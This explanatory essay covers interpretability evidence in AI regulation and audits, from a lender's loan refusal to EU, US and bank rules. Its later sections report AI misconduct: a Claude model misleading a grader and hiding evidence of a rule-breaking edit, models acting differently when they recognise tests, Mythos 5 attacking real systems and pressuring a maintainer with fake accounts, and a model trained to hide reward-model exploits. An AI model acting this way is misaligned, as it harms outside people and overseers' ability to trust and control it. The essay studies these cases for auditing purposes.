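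But internal explanations can also be false, and several circuits may account for the same decision. So they would be most useful to an investigator who can test them, and least useful in the lender's letter to Mara. If a lender has to use a language model, running her file through it repeatedly would give her more information and cost much less.

### When the lender can't see inside

Many companies use language models that run on the provider's computers. A lender that does this sends the application file through an interface and receives text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. It can't see the model's activations, so it can't use a probe, make an attribution graph or edit a direction. Karvonen and Marks had the same limitation with the closed models, so they tested those only through their inputs and outputs.

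The lender could still use reruns and factor scores. If the provider doesn't supply probabilities, the lender can count how often the model approves each version of the file. It could also ask the model to state a probability, as AlMarri and colleagues did, although that number may not match how often the model would approve. If Mara asks for an explanation six months later and the provider has replaced the model, the tests would only show how the new model treats her file. A careful lender would run them when it makes the decision and keep the results.

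A lender that runs an open model itself can examine the model's activations, but it would still have to pay for the computing that attribution graphs require. It would also need people who can test hypotheses drawn from a graph, and one expert in the study by Dhaini and colleagues thought that few companies had enough expertise even for advanced conventional methods. With a closed model, only the provider can examine the activations, and it would need Mara's file and the lender's exact instructions to the model to explain why she was refused.

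## What developers and users of AI must document and oversee

Mara's lender owes her an explanation, but both the lender and the company that built the model also answer to regulators. Their duties to regulators concern the whole system, so evidence from inside the model could in principle be more useful for meeting those duties than it is to Mara. None of the main European or American rules requires a developer to explain a model's internal mechanism, although several allow such evidence.

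### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider. A lender that instructs a general-purpose model to assess loan applications gives the model a high-risk purpose, so Article 25 treats the lender as the provider even if it trained nothing. From December 2027, the lender would have to document the system, though it may have access to the underlying model only through an interface. The model's developer must tell such customers about the model's capabilities and limitations, but does not have to give them the model's activations.

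According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, a provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. It must show authorities that the system complies with the Act. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which include the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the main design decisions and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters".

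That last phrase comes closest to requiring a mechanistic account. Engineers call a language model's weights its parameters, so a strict reader could demand an explanation of what billions of weights do, which nobody could supply. But the phrase appears in a list of design specifications, alongside choices people make, so it more plausibly refers to the most important inputs and settings. A provider could also describe the "general logic" without looking inside the model. Mara's lender might write that a language model reads the file, software turns its probabilities into a decision, and a loan officer reviews refusals.

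Annex IV requires much more evidence about behaviour, including signed test reports, accuracy for particular groups, potentially discriminatory impacts and foreseeable unintended outcomes. Internal evidence could improve this testing. In the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks, most of the bias that appeared with realistic prompts did not appear with simple ones. A provider that found its model relying on directions related to race would have a reason to run harder tests before signing the report. The Commission can amend Annex IV in light of technical progress, so it could require internal evidence later without a new act of parliament.

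Article 13 concerns what the provider tells the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A loan officer can do this without knowing which attention heads produced the output, but needs to know what the output means and when it is unreliable. In Mara's case, the model gave "approve" a probability of 23%. The instructions should state that this figure is not an applicant's chance of repaying the loan, and that a second run might approve an applicant the first run rejected.

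The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider could probably leave this item out if its system has no such function. But if the system writes reasons for its decisions, the provider should disclose that those reasons may omit a factor that affected the decision, because the instructions must be complete and correct.

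Only Article 14, on human oversight, mentions tools for interpretation. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The words "for example" suggest that a provider may use other means. It is less clear whether a method counts as available if it exists only in research or takes an expert several hours per case. The duty covers only what is appropriate and proportionate, so a lender would be unlikely to need an attribution graph for every loan it refuses. If a cheap and reliable tool existed, a provider would find it harder to justify leaving it out.

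The same article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A fluent account of the model's activity could worsen that tendency. A loan officer who reads that the model "was concerned about unstable income" might stop checking the file, even if the description is false.

### General-purpose models and frontier laws

Separate duties have applied to general-purpose models in the EU since August 2025. Their developers must document the architecture, the training process and the main design choices. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act.

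For the most capable models, companies that sign the Code must assess severe risks and report the results to the EU's AI Office. The assessment covers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. The Code suggests methods such as benchmarks, simulations and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. A developer may add evidence from activations, but the Code does not require an explanation of the model's internal mechanisms. After a serious incident, the developer must analyse the root cause, including what contributed to the model's output. Internal evidence could help, though inputs, logs and failed safeguards will often be enough.

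American state laws on frontier models, the most capable ones, mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's law will give them 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

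These laws don't require an explanation of how a model works internally either. But California's definition of a critical incident includes some cases in which a model uses deception against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring. Logs show what the model did. Whether it was deceiving anyone depends partly on what information it was acting on, and its activations could provide evidence of that.

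### Model risk at American banks

If Mara's lender were a large American bank, federal supervisors would also examine how it manages its models. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their main guidance on this, which dated from 2011, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it probably doesn't cover the language model in Mara's case.

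For conventional models, the guidance recommends checking whether the design is sound. It suggests that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical for some models than evaluating the theory behind them. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it.

A bank that uses a language model still has to decide which controls are appropriate, and supervisors can act if poor risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Regulation B still requires the bank to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. But Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that supervisors now offer less detailed advice, since the agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models. In April, KPMG (2026) reported that the agencies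 planned to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Developers already voluntarily use evidence from inside their models. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in words, to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and Claude replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the auditors changed the drink to champagne.

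Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language Claude was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. Claude seemed to be guessing the user's native language from weak cues. The auditors suspected faulty training examples and later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. Anyone with access to the data can check this finding without trusting the descriptions. Retraining the model without those examples would be the most direct test of whether they caused the problem.

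The audit also produced evidence that Claude often recognised tests without writing that they were tests. In the blackmail scenario that Anthropic also gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the method found signs of this recognition on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark.

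If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results in the test report a provider has to sign may not predict how the model behaves with customers. The share of responses flagged for test awareness generally rose and fell as expected in the researchers' checks, but it does not measure how strongly Claude believed anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions.

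Auditors could instead ask Claude afterwards whether it had been taking a test. The researchers object that Claude might then notice clues it had missed at the time, or answer dishonestly. A verbaliser has less to reason from because it receives only one activation, but it may also infer more than the activation contains.

Internal evidence has also helped auditors interpret conduct that was already visible. In a training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, which the instructions had forbidden, and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. Text descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports another case, in which the model gave itself permission to edit a file and then removed the evidence, calling this tidying. Internal representations of concealment were active, and the action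 was described as a "cleanup to avoid detection" in the text descriptions. The representations and descriptions support each other, but they are less independent than two separate experiments because both depend on the same activations. An auditor could have found the macro by reading the script. The internal evidence mainly concerned why the model had added the false statement.

### What the models knew during real attacks

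Investigators faced a similar question after Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents and suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this mainly on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly described the internet as simulated.

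In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have drawn strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

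Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed part of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, as it had before. It gave up its original route only when a message stated unambiguously that it was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

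The researchers then looked for doubts the model had not written down. Besides natural language autoencoders, they used the "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

| Internal evidence | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Template lens readings for words such as "probably" | 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text | The difference is small, and the lens gives scores only for single words |
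| Descriptions suggesting that the environment was real | 44 of the 234 actions where the model's text called it simulated | Descriptions can contain inventions |
| Descriptions suggesting that the model was rationalising its answers to questions | 103 of 2,430 answers | The model was arguing that its actions were harmless, so a description might simply summarise the argument |

Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive on its own. The finding that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased depends mostly on the replays and the separate copies, neither of which requires access to activations. The internal evidence also weakly suggests that the model had doubts it did not express.

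The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a separate incident on 28 July. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

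Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, in August, the institute did not know when the model had understood that its actions were real. Two inquiries followed in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions had affected real people and organisations.

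For its own inquiry, AISI used transcripts that included the models' full written reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to remember its earlier work, then let the model continue in a simulation. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although by then it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in three of 25 samples.

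The written reasoning also showed how the model justified itself. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent, even though human programmers who use AI assistants keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model may have engaged in "motivated reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue.

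These experiments can't show whether the model internally represented the maintainer as real while it was attacking. Asking it separately doesn't settle this, because the results depended on which question was asked. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did. AISI could conclude that Mythos 5 was unsafe in this setting without settling the question, because the model kept attacking despite strong evidence that its target was real.

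Internal evidence could be more useful for explaining why newer models attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. If the cause was awareness, the improvement might disappear in real use. To check, researchers could suppress the activity associated with recognising a test and run the scenario again, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

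### What a clean audit can show

One confirmed example is enough to establish that a model has a problem, but to show that it has none, an auditor would have to cover every relevant situation with a method that never misses. Anthropic's audits before release had not alerted it to misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

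Even a search of past records can miss incidents. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It later discovered other tests with internet access, and a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is much better evidence than the first search provided, but only about past behaviour.

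Methods that use activations can also miss information. In the blackmail scenario, the autoencoder's descriptions showed that Claude suspected a test less often than Claude's own writing did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens next to Claude's written suspicion did not mention it.

The choice of layer also affects what an audit finds. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known faults in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Agents with an autoencoder for a layer just before the model's midpoint could identify this aim without seeing the training data. An autoencoder for a layer two-thirds of the way through often revealed the model's individual habits but not the aim behind them, so an auditor with only that autoencoder might have missed the main problem.

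Suppose 20 of 100 models have a hidden problem, and a method detects 60% of such problems but wrongly flags 5% of sound models. It flags 12 models with a problem and four without, so 75% of its alarms are correct. Each alarm also gives the auditor something specific to test, which can help separate the 12 from the four. The method clears the other 84 models, but eight of these, almost one in ten, have a problem, and the auditor has no indication of which eight. Repeating the test may not help, because a method that reads the wrong layer will keep missing the same problem.

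Auditors can estimate the detection rate by planting problems in other models, as Anthropic did with Haiku. But a planted problem may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and researchers already knew which layer was likely to reveal the one in Haiku. Developers could also undermine the method by rewarding models for activity with harmless-looking descriptions. Dubach warns that the models may then learn to satisfy the reader.

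An auditor who uses internal evidence in the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should therefore state which layers and situations the tests covered, how often the method found planted problems, and how other tests confirmed any alarms. The auditor could then report finding no hidden aim under those conditions, but could not certify that the model has none.
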